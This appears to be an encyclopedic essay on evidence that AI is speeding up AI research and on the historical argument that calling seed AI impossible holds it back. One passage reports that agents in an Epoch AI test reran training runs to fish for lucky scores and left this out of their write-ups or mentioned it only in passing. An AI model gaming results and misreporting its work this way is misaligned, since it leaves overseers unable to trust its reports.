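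Anthropic wrote that eightfold almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. When code takes less effort to write, people also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but no manager would have assigned someone to them for that long, so counting them as four years of work exaggerates their value. Writing code faster also moves the delay to other steps, and at Anthropic, human review of the code has become a new bottleneck.

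The code figure is still informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, every standard economic model Kwa tried of how coding combines with other work implied that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa presents this as a personal view that others at METR dispute. The assumption about quality is the weak point, although many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own.

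Staff estimates are worse evidence. In March, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams answered a poll on how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized the sample size and question framing of an earlier survey of this kind, and noted its own finding that people judge such gains poorly.

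A timed task does not rely on self-report. Anthropic gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as a gain in real training, because it depends on how inefficient the original program was.

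METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 while they spent eight hours speeding up a similar program. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours of human work to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes it much less likely that this difference arose because better researchers chose the better model. But the pilot used only one task, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

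| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, 2026 against 2024 |
| 4 times | Anthropic | Staff members' estimates of their own output, March 2026 |
| 12 times | Brinsa | Staff members' estimates of their own speed, October 2026 |
| 52 times | Anthropic | Speed of one small program after Claude rewrote it |
| 1.8 times | METR | Human time saved on one task by a newer model |
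| 1.9 times | Bot Mutiny | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores against the earlier rate |

Only the last row is about how fast the models themselves get better, and it is one of the smallest.

### OpenAI's research intern

In 2025, OpenAI publicly set a target of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That month, it announced that it had one. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google DeepMind has been vaguer. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, predicted in 2025 that such a system was a few years away.

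The September figures show that, until June, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By the November report, that had risen to $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. These figures measure how much AI the researchers used, so they include runs that failed.

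In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. According to the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced.

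Even these rates are hard to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. They may delegate more ambitious work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those, which would make progress look greater than it is.

### Research that agents could not do

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could come up with a new method themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently published SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on a graphics chip and no internet access, and told it to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one.

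Neither model found a method comparable to the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. With equal training time, and without the parts that broke the rules, it achieved 15%, and even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%.

The agents' reports were also misleading. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation in the scores. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A laboratory that relied on such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

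Two newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the idea was hard to implement as well as to think of. The difficulty of implementing it is more surprising, given how well these models write code.

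In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, which no model could have seen. The papers' authors judged the answers, so the evaluation didn't rely on a test score. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. They knew the subject as well as anyone, though they may have favored approaches like their own. Two papers are a very small sample, but the pattern of sound engineering and weak research matches what companies report from their own experience.

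Results are similar for ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models averaged 65% of the available marks. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the newest models fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

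### How both sets of results can be true

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, with 60 spent writing and running code and 40 spent deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and does nothing else, the project takes 46 days. The team works about 2.2 times as fast, even though its AI agents can't do the project alone. Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. tested agents working without people, while METR studied a company where people supply the judgment the agents lack.

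If a 100-day research project consists of 60 days of coding and 40 days of deciding what to do and interpreting results, speeding up the coding alone can't make the project more than 2.5 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require AI to take over some of the deciding and interpreting.

Anthropic's experiments suggest where AI systems can do AI research. In one, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A strong model that learned only from its weak supervisor would score 0%, and one trained on correct answers would score 100%. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

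*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, distinguishes tasks whose success is easy to verify from open-ended research. That distinction explains most of the pattern, but it doesn't quite fit Epoch AI's test, which also had a numerical score. The quality of the score may explain the difference. A program's running time is quick to measure, and repeating the measurement gives nearly the same answer. Measuring the value of a training method takes many hours of computing, and the result varies by chance, which is why rerunning the same method could look like progress. Tasks therefore range from those with a fast, reliable score to those where experts have to read the work and judge its quality.

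A task can be called "open-ended" because only its method is open or because its goal is open too. Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one such task, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs and nobody knew why. The method was open, but success was already defined as stopping the crashes. In the papers that Kirgis and colleagues used, deciding what would count as a good answer was part of the work.

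Another of Anthropic's tests measured research judgment directly. The company found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The improvement over five months is evidence that the models' judgment is getting better, but these moments were easy to improve on because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

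METR's main result comes from the checkable end of this range, because the AECI combines benchmarks, which mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Models may therefore be improving twice as fast at work that computers can grade, and more slowly at choosing what to investigate. If so, benchmark scores would overstate how much each new model helps to build the next one.

### Competing readings

Some observers think that full automation is close. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks AI might fully automate its own development in 2027. He quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, which has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of the year. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year,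 although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. People with this view also point to recent forecasts that were too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has published detailed estimates of this effect, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

METR's result should shift forecasts like Greenblatt's, but it isn't enough to support the one-year extrapolation. That extrapolation assumes that each gain makes the next one come sooner, while the public graph shows a single change of slope, not a slope that keeps rising. It also assumes that open-ended research will follow the same curve as coding. Anthropic similarly suggests in its essay that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that models lack until they acquire it. Models have acquired many such abilities, but mostly from plentiful examples or fast feedback, and both are scarce for choosing good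 research directions.

Anthropic's second argument doesn't depend on agents having research taste. Most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and agents are already good at that. A researcher with cheap, fast agents can also try twenty ideas instead of picking the best two, so quantity partly makes up for judgment. This is a good reason to expect further speed-ups, but it doesn't imply that AI research will stop needing people, and testing each idea still requires chips.

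In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on changes in AI's abilities. Results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues support the existence of the chasm but don't show that it is growing, since neither group has repeated its test over time, and Owen and Bye think that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. The argument about organizations is stronger for the wider economy than for AI companies, which have reorganized their work around agents within about a year.

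Google and Anthropic, assessing models from the same year, gave different answers about whether AI is transforming their research. Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, and FutureSearch put the chance that Google reports crossing one before the end of 2027 at roughly 31%. Each company defines its own thresholds, so the different answers don't prove that Google is behind Anthropic.

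### Is this a seed AI?

None of these systems is a seed AI as Yudkowsky defined the term in 1999. Claude can read and edit the programs that train its successors, but most of its ability lies in an enormous set of learned numbers, which neither Claude nor its developers can yet understand and rewrite the way a programmer rewrites source code. Training a successor also leaves Claude itself unchanged. Yudkowsky's looser 2002 definition lets human programmers do most of the early work, but it still requires a system designed to understand and modify itself. OpenAI comes closest in its intentions. It wants an automated researcher whose work enables "iterative improvements", but it hasn't built one.

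Recursive self-improvement is a less demanding standard than seed AI, because people can take part and the improved system can be a successor. Anthropic probably meets this standard already. If AI caused most of the company's speed-up, as METR believes, then better models are improving the company's ability to build even better ones.

The next few generations of models should help to show whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. If it is above the threshold in the growth models, Anthropic's scores will rise at three and then four times the old rate, even without a faster supply of chips. If it is below, the doubled pace will level off or fall back, though each new model will still be better than the last.

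## The argument that assuming impossibility prevents success

Nobody has built a seed AI or proved that nobody can. Some supporters conclude that people should try, and that calling the project impossible does harm. Their full argument has five premises:

1. People rarely attempt what they think is impossible.
2. People have achieved feats that experts had declared impossible, because somebody tried anyway.
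3. A failed attempt costs little compared with what a success would bring.
4. A seed AI resembles those feats more than it resembles a perpetual motion machine.
5. Success would be good.

These points come from Yudkowsky's writings of 1998 to 2002, messages on the Extropians list (an email forum for people who hoped technology would remove human limits) and older ideas about failed predictions. No single early text states them all.

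### The early texts

In December 1998, a member of the list wrote that it would be extraordinary for an extropian to think AI impossible. Anders Sandberg disagreed, mentioning that he thought faster-than-light travel was impossible. Yudkowsky (1998) agreed with Sandberg that nobody should favor either answer for emotional, political or social reasons. He called the possibility of AI an open question "to be resolved by experiment". He argued that even if the brain relied on something no computer can reproduce, researchers could dissect neurons until they could copy the effect in silicon. He expected AI to be possible, but he didn't present the usefulness of that belief as a reason to hold it.

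In *The Plan to Singularity*, a plan for building a seed AI, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed that attempts are cheap. The plan estimated that about $100,000 would start the work, and that it would need $300,000 in reserve to last three years. In a message that September, Yudkowsky wrote that speeding up AI took little more than a desktop computer and a compiler. For comparison, OpenAI's median researcher now uses $100,000 of AI in about 42 days, at list prices.

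These sums only paid for a start. The plan described a true mind as too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and relied on an industry of companies and volunteer programmers to do most of the work. Billy Brown, another list member, hoped to pay for it by selling programming tools, beginning with programs of about 1,000 lines and working up to 10 million. So the early supporters had a good case only for the low cost of starting.

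In the plan, Yudkowsky also answered people who pointed to AI's disappointing record. He counted only one previous attempt to design an actual mind, Lenat's Eurisko, and thought it had done "pretty well". That count leaves out the stalled learning programs that led researchers to speak of a bootstrap fallacy. Also, a single attempt that eventually stopped making progress is little evidence either way about whether a seed AI is possible.

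The plan assumed that readers wanted a smarter-than-human AI. It urged haste mainly because Yudkowsky expected that nanotechnology weapons would otherwise destroy humanity, possibly within about ten years. By February 2002, he had added "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is benevolent toward people, to the definition of a seed AI, and guessed that it would take 10% of the effort. That amounts to conceding that success is good only if the builders make the AI benevolent.

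### Clarke's failure of nerve

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who collected confident but mistaken predictions of impossibility. In a 1962 chapter, reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), he said a "failure of nerve" occurs when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't see where they lead. His main example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who rejected heavier-than-air flight when the basic facts of aeronautics had already been published.

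Clarke distinguished a failure of nerve from a "failure of imagination", in which the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that nobody has discovered yet. He put Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear power in the second group. He thought such mistakes less blameworthy than failures of nerve, which he saw as a kind of cowardice.

People who doubt seed AI can't be guilty of a failure of nerve in Clarke's sense. The pioneers of rocketry had worked out the basic equations of space travel years before the experts stopped ridiculing them, but nobody has an equivalent theory of self-improving minds, and estimates of returns to research fall on both sides of the threshold. The doubters may lack imagination, but nobody can show that until someone makes the missing discovery.

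The analogy with flight was also used to defend space travel. In a 1935 book on rockets, P. E. Cleator, the founder of the British Interplanetary Society, reminded readers that flight had once been thought impossible. A reviewer in *Nature* answered that such an analogy "may be misleading" and dismissed space travel as "essentially impracticable". Although he was badly wrong about space travel, he was right about the analogy, because the success of airplanes was no evidence that a rocket could leave the Earth. That evidence came from the rocket pioneers' calculations.

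The 1999 edition of Clarke's book, quoted by Arsov (2025) in *Quotes*, lists sixteen things that people imagined long before they achieved them, if they ever did. The list includes flying machines, submarines and spaceships, but also telepathy, levitation and communication with the dead. Clarke himself wrote that some of the sixteen might be impossible, though he didn't say which. Citing only the successes makes bold ideas look much more promising than they are.

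He was less careful when he concluded that anything theoretically possible will happen "if it is desired greatly enough". No failure could count against this claim, because one can always reply that nobody wanted the thing enough.

Clarke offers some support for the premise that people avoid what they think they can't do. He recalled that the space enthusiasts of the 1930s would have been "completely discouraged" if they had known that space vehicles would cost billions of dollars. This is one man's recollection, and it concerns cost rather than impossibility, but it suggests that beliefs about what is feasible affect how hard people try.

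### When disbelief can make itself true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Merton (1948) explained how a false belief can bring about the result it predicts. He imagined a healthy bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Anyone who repeated the rumor can then cite the failure as proof. Merton called this pattern a "reign of error".

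Supporters of seed AI can tell a similar story. Researchers think that a seed AI is impossible, so they don't try to build one. No seed AI appears, and the researchers take its absence as confirmation.

But Merton also noted that this happens only in human affairs, since predictions about Halley's comet don't affect its orbit. Similarly, opinions can't change whether logic and physics allow a seed AI. They can affect whether anyone builds one by 2040, as they affected the bank. Disbelief therefore can't make a seed AI impossible, but it can keep people from building one and from finding out whether it could be built.

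Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a stricter test. A belief is self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have changed the outcome, and if at least some of the people involved mistake their own influence for an independent fact. Suppose that every AI researcher had believed in seed AI since 1998. If they would have built one by now, the general disbelief was self-fulfilling. If all their attempts would have failed, the disbelief was correct. The absence of a seed AI today is consistent with both possibilities, so the argument can't use the lack of attempts as evidence that an attempt would have worked.

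Researchers can sometimes distinguish the two by experiment. Biggs describes studies in which researchers told teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, had unusual potential, and later compared those pupils' results with their classmates'. Nobody can rerun the history of AI this way, but someone could give research teams the same unsolved problem, tell half of them that a solution exists, and see whether those teams get further.

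A bank run also differs from an invention in that it takes many depositors acting on the rumor, while an invention needs only one team that ignores the general opinion. This creates a tension between two of the premises. If attempts are as cheap as Yudkowsky thought in 1999, a few believers can pay for their own, and everyone else's disbelief hardly matters. If attempts are expensive, disbelief among funders can stop them, but then a failed attempt is no longer a small loss. The argument is strongest when an attempt costs too much for enthusiasts but little for a government or a large company.

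Disbelief can also have the opposite effect. Merton mentions the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes people's behavior. Some people take "impossible" as a challenge, and Yudkowsky may have been one of them. In August 1999, two months after he called building a smarter-than-human AI his life goal, he said that coding one was "as close to impossibility as I care to flirt with".

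### Why hard problems look impossible

In 2008, Yudkowsky added a psychological explanation. When people call something impossible without a proof, he argued, they mean only that they can't see how to do it. Someone who doesn't understand a subject won't see a solution, and can easily conclude that there isn't one. After a year or two of work, the problem may look merely difficult, but people who think it is impossible never do that work, so it continues to look impossible to them.

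This is probably the best explanation of how the belief becomes self-perpetuating, because it doesn't assume the doubters are cowardly or dishonest. They accurately report that they see no way forward, partly because they haven't looked for long.

His own case is weaker support than it first appears, because a problem can seem easier to someone who hasn't yet noticed the hard parts as well as to someone who has understood it. In 1998, he told a potential backer that a seed AI would take thirty years and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Within two years, he thought a small organization could begin, and he helped found one. By 2008, he considered that early strategy entirely wrong. So the problem had come to look easier to him while he was following a plan that wouldn't have worked.

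Yudkowsky also qualified his advice. He wrote that most people should stick to what is possible, that attempting the impossible can waste years of a person's life, and that knowing when to give up is an important skill.

### What the odds can justify

Trying something doesn't require believing that it will work. Let p be the chance that the feat is possible at all, and q the chance that a particular attempt succeeds if it is. Let V be the value of success and C the cost of the attempt. If harm from success is left aside, the attempt pays when

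p × q × V > C.

Suppose that p is 0.05, q is 0.2, V is 1,000 and C is 5. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10, twice the cost, so the attempt is worth making even though it has a 99% chance of failing.

Someone who accepts these numbers should also think there is a 95% chance that the feat is impossible. The calculation justifies acting as if it were possible, but gives no reason to believe that it is. Yudkowsky took this attitude in *The Plan to Singularity*. He assumed that some unlikely events would happen, such as finding a funder, because the plan needed them and they seemed "worth a shot".

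Researchers also have to revise a working assumption when attempts fail. Each failure lowers the chance that the feat is possible from p to p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq). The table applies this formula to the example, assuming that every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success.

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the feat is possible | Expected gain from another attempt |
|---|---|---|
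| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 4.0% | 8.1 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2.1% | 4.2 |

Only the first four attempts are worth making. If nobody tries, the estimate stays at 5% and the belief in impossibility persists untested. The belief that a feat is possible can persist just as well if its supporters blame every failure on a lack of money or effort and never revise p.

Costs also fall if people can stop early. Suppose the first stage of an attempt costs 1 of the 5 units and shows that 80% of attempts are hopeless. The average cost is then 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8, while the expected gain is still 10. This is a good reason to fund small first steps even when the full attempt will probably fail.

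Other changes to the example make the attempt look worse. *The Plan to Singularity* recommends judging an action by how much it changes the probability of each outcome, not by how probable the outcomes are. Suppose other people are already working on the feat and have a 15% chance of success if it is possible, and one more project would raise that chance to 20%. The extra project then adds only 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 2.5, which is half its cost. C should also include the value of whatever else the same people and money could have achieved.

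In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) thought it moderately likely that a superintelligence would conclude that no goal has any value, but he ignored this possibility because it "cancels out" of decisions about where to put effort. If nothing matters, no choice is better than any other. It would be a mistake to use the same reasoning to ignore the possibility that a seed AI cannot be built, because the money and years spent trying could have gone to other projects that were worth doing.

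### Perpetual motion passes the same test

Unless something constrains the choice of p, the formula also justifies trying to build a perpetual motion machine. Unlimited free energy would be very valuable, so let V be a billion. Suppose an inventor generously puts p at one in a million and keeps q at 0.2. The expected gain is then 200, forty times the cost of 5. If a skeptic lowers p to one in a billion, the inventor can get the same expected gain by making V a thousand times larger.

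The probability of success, p, has to be estimated from evidence about the feat, not from the size of the prize. One in a million is not a cautious estimate just because it is small. Generations of inventors have failed to build a perpetual motion machine, and a working one would contradict the conservation of energy. If the prize, V, is a billion, the attempt loses money on average when p is below one in 40 million, and the evidence puts p far below that.

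For a seed AI, the answer depends on small differences in p. In the original example, the attempt pays if p is 3% and loses money if p is 2%, but nobody can measure p that precisely. *The Plan to Singularity* sensibly says that this method is the wrong way to make a decision if small changes in the assumptions reverse the advice.

### Is a seed AI more like flight?

The premise that a seed AI resembles flight more than perpetual motion is partly right. No known law or theorem excludes a machine that improves itself far beyond human ability, so the comparison with perpetual motion fails. Self-rewriting programs, and AI systems that help build their successors, have also made real gains, so 5% looks too low for the chance that a seed AI is possible in principle. The comparison with flight is weaker, because birds showed that flight was possible and seed AI has no such example. In 1998, when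 Hanson asked what the forecasts for seed AI rested on, if not on other cases of growth, Yudkowsky himself replied that it was "not a time for analogic reasoning". The premise also ignores feats that are possible in principle but may remain out of reach for centuries, like a crewed flight to another star. The gains so far are too limited to show whether a seed AI is more like the airplane or the starship. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about q, the chance that a particular attempt would succeed, and other inventions that once seemed impossible are weak evidence about it.

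## Flight, nuclear energy and other feats once called impossible

Supporters of seed AI cite airplanes and nuclear energy as feats that experts called impossible and that people achieved by trying anyway. For these examples to support the claim that assuming a feat is impossible can hold research back, experts must have called the feat impossible, their verdict must have discouraged people from trying, and those who succeeded must have rejected or ignored it. Popular quotations are unreliable evidence of what experts said, because many have the wrong wording, the wrong context or no known source.

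### The doubters of flight

Simon Newcomb, the astronomer who was Clarke's main example, is famous for calling heavier-than-air flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". According to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Simon Newcomb*, people always quote that sentence without a source. His documented opinion is the narrower one that flight was impossible in practice. An essay in Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), based on an article of October 1903, states that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could make a practicable machine for long flights. He would have changed his mind given a way to reverse gravity, or a metal a hundred times as strong as steel together with some new force to exploit it. He expected more from such discoveries than from clever construction with steel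 and cloth.

His main argument was that larger flying machines have more trouble lifting their own weight. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He reasoned that a watchmaker might build a machine that could carry a button, but larger copies would perform worse and worse, and a pilot would be far too heavy.

The arithmetic is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed. The doubled machine needs twice as much lift from each square foot of wing, and it gets this by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb wrote in the same essay that a fast enough plane could bear any weight, but he couldn't see how a pilot would land one. He also conceded to Alexander Graham Bell that the law applies only to enlarged copies of a single model.

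Experimenters had already made progress on landing. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a speech to engineers in Chicago, Wright (1901) reported that he and his brother had landed a glider at more than 20 miles an hour without harm to machine or pilot. He also said that the German Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides. Newcomb's essay discusses three builders of powered machines and kites but doesn't mention gliders. That omission fits Yudkowsky's explanation that a problem looks impossible to people who haven't studied it for long.

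The physicist Lord Kelvin gave even less of an argument. In December 1896, Baden Baden-Powell of Britain's Aeronautical Society invited him to join, and Kelvin replied that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning. Pritchard reproduces the letter in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*. Lists of bad predictions tend to quote Kelvin as saying, more bluntly, that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but Mr. Miskatonic, writing in the online forum thread *The Wright Flyer*, could find a source only for the letter.

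Disbelief seems to have kept people away from flight research. The Aeronautical Society had five guineas left in late 1896, and 39 members the following March. Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced Wright's speech, said his profession had avoided the subject because of the "odium" attached to it. But he also said that engineers who did look into it gave up with good reason, because engines weighed too much. The lightest steam engine weighed 60 pounds per horsepower in the mid-1880s, but by 1901 some weighed 10.

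Paul Christiano suggests a less dramatic explanation in a discussion of technological forecasting with Ngo and colleagues, which is that few people worked on flight because early aircraft were worth so little. If so, the Wrights differed from other engineers more in what they cared about than in what they thought possible. But low value can't be the whole explanation, because interest in France revived without aircraft becoming any more valuable. A biography reproduced by Dayton History Books reports that belief in flying machines was at its lowest there when Chanute described the Wrights' gliding, and that the news caused a great revival of interest.

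### What the Wright brothers believed

In a 1909 legal deposition, reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur Wright recalled that people treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". He and his brother believed it was possible because thousands of very different animals fly. Since they had a reason for their belief, they didn't need to adopt it as a working assumption, as some supporters of seed AI recommend doing for seed AI.

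The Wrights then lost confidence when their 1901 glider lifted much less than it should have, and Wilbur made a gloomy prediction that now exists in three versions. In his own account, quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*, he said that people would fly some day but "it would not be within our lifetime". Orville later remembered him saying a thousand years, and Time prints that version as Wilbur's own words. The third version, fifty years, comes from a remark that Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* lists without a source, though historians usually trace it to a speech he gave in Paris in 1908. All three versions are about when people would fly, so even at his most discouraged, Wilbur didn't call flight impossible.

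Wilbur's pessimism still nearly ended the project. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits Chanute's invitation to speak in Chicago with saving it. A few weeks after his prediction, Wilbur told the engineers there that wings and engines were good enough and balance was the only major problem left. The brothers also began to measure lift for themselves. O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn...* quotes their biographer Fred Kelly, who reports that Orville later found the bad results encouraging in a way, because they meant that more knowledge was needed, not that flight was impossible.

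Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, believed in flight at least as firmly as the Wrights did. According to Smithsonian Magazine, most enthusiasts would have expected him to succeed first. He had a powerful engine and $50,000 from the War Department, but his pilot had no practice in the air. According to American Heritage, his machine crashed on 7 October and again on 8 December 1903, and *The New York Times* urged him to stop. The Wrights flew nine days after the second crash. They had worked for four years on the problem of control, which Langley had not solved.

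*They Wouldn't Believe* (Kelly, 1955) describes how, even after an airplane had flown, American journalists missed the story because they could not believe it.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *The Times* reported the remark the next day, so it is authentic. He was referring to the method physicists used at the time, which was to split light atoms by firing protons at them. Nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released, and Rutherford was right that it would never be a source of power.

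Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that Rutherford was dismissing net energy from atomic fission. He can't have been, because nobody discovered fission until December 1938. Clarke's label for Rutherford's mistake, a failure of imagination, fits better.

Rutherford's remark provoked the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who read about it in London. Szilard recalled decades later that experts who said something could not be done had always irritated him. While walking through the city, he realized that neutrons might succeed where protons failed, because an atomic nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. He patented the idea in 1934 and spent years looking for a suitable element.

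The story is an imperfect example for supporters of seed AI, because Szilard didn't find the element. On 21 December 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held one of his patents in secret, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it. That same week, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported the result that turned out to be fission. They made this breakthrough while studying the products of neutron bombardment, and had no plans for a power source. Because of his early work on chain reactions, Szilard saw the importance of fission immediately, and he withdrew his letter a few weeks later.

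In 1939, Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was unlikely rather than impossible. Yudkowsky writes that Fermi was 90% confident it was impossible, but in the source, Szilard's memoir, Fermi calls it a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asks what that means, answers ten percent. Rabi replies that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi began experiments on uranium within weeks, and in December 1942 he ran the first self-sustaining reactor. Yudkowsky, who says he did not keep the citation, adds that Fermi later estimated that useful nuclear power was fifty years away.

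Fermi is therefore a good example of someone who tried something without believing it would work. A ten percent chance was enough to justify the first experiments, which were cheap, and their results justified bigger ones.

### The German uranium project

Pessimism may have stopped an attempt to build an atomic bomb in Germany. The German army took up uranium research in 1939, and by early 1942 its scientists knew of two routes to a bomb. They could separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, or use a reactor to make the element now called plutonium. An army report of February 1942 estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive material, similar to American estimates at the time.

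Germany's leading physicists doubted that a bomb could be built soon, but none called it impossible in principle. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Werner Heisenberg and other scientists in June 1942. He recalled in his memoirs being told that a bomb would take at least two years even with full support, and he was surprised at how little money and material they requested. That autumn they spoke of three or four years, and he gave up on the bomb. The army had already handed most of the work to a civilian research council. Research on reactors continued at roughly a thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which spent about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak.

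The Germans also made mistakes. Their planned reactor needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1941, Walther Bothe found that graphite absorbed too many, almost certainly because his sample was impure. The project then relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and bombers shut down in 1943. In the United States, Szilard suspected impurities and pressed manufacturers for purer graphite, which Fermi used in his reactor. However, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, also noticed the problem, and army officials seem to have decided that purifying graphite would cost more than heavy water.

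A second mistake concerned the size of a bomb. In August 1945, the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. When the news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. He then explained to Hahn how much uranium-235 a bomb would need:

1. A powerful explosion has to split about 10²⁴ nuclei. If each fission causes two more, that takes about 80 doublings, because 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴.
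2. A neutron travels about 6 cm before it causes the next fission, and each time it sets off in a random direction. After 80 such steps, it is typically √80 × 6, or about 54 cm, from where it started.
3. The bomb therefore needs a radius of about 54 cm.

A uranium sphere of that size would weigh more than ten tonnes, although the figures Heisenberg mentioned that evening were nearer one or two tonnes. The third step is wrong because neutrons can escape without stopping the reaction, as long as those that stay inside cause more than one new fission each on average. A sphere with a radius of about 8.5 cm, weighing roughly 50 kilograms, is enough.

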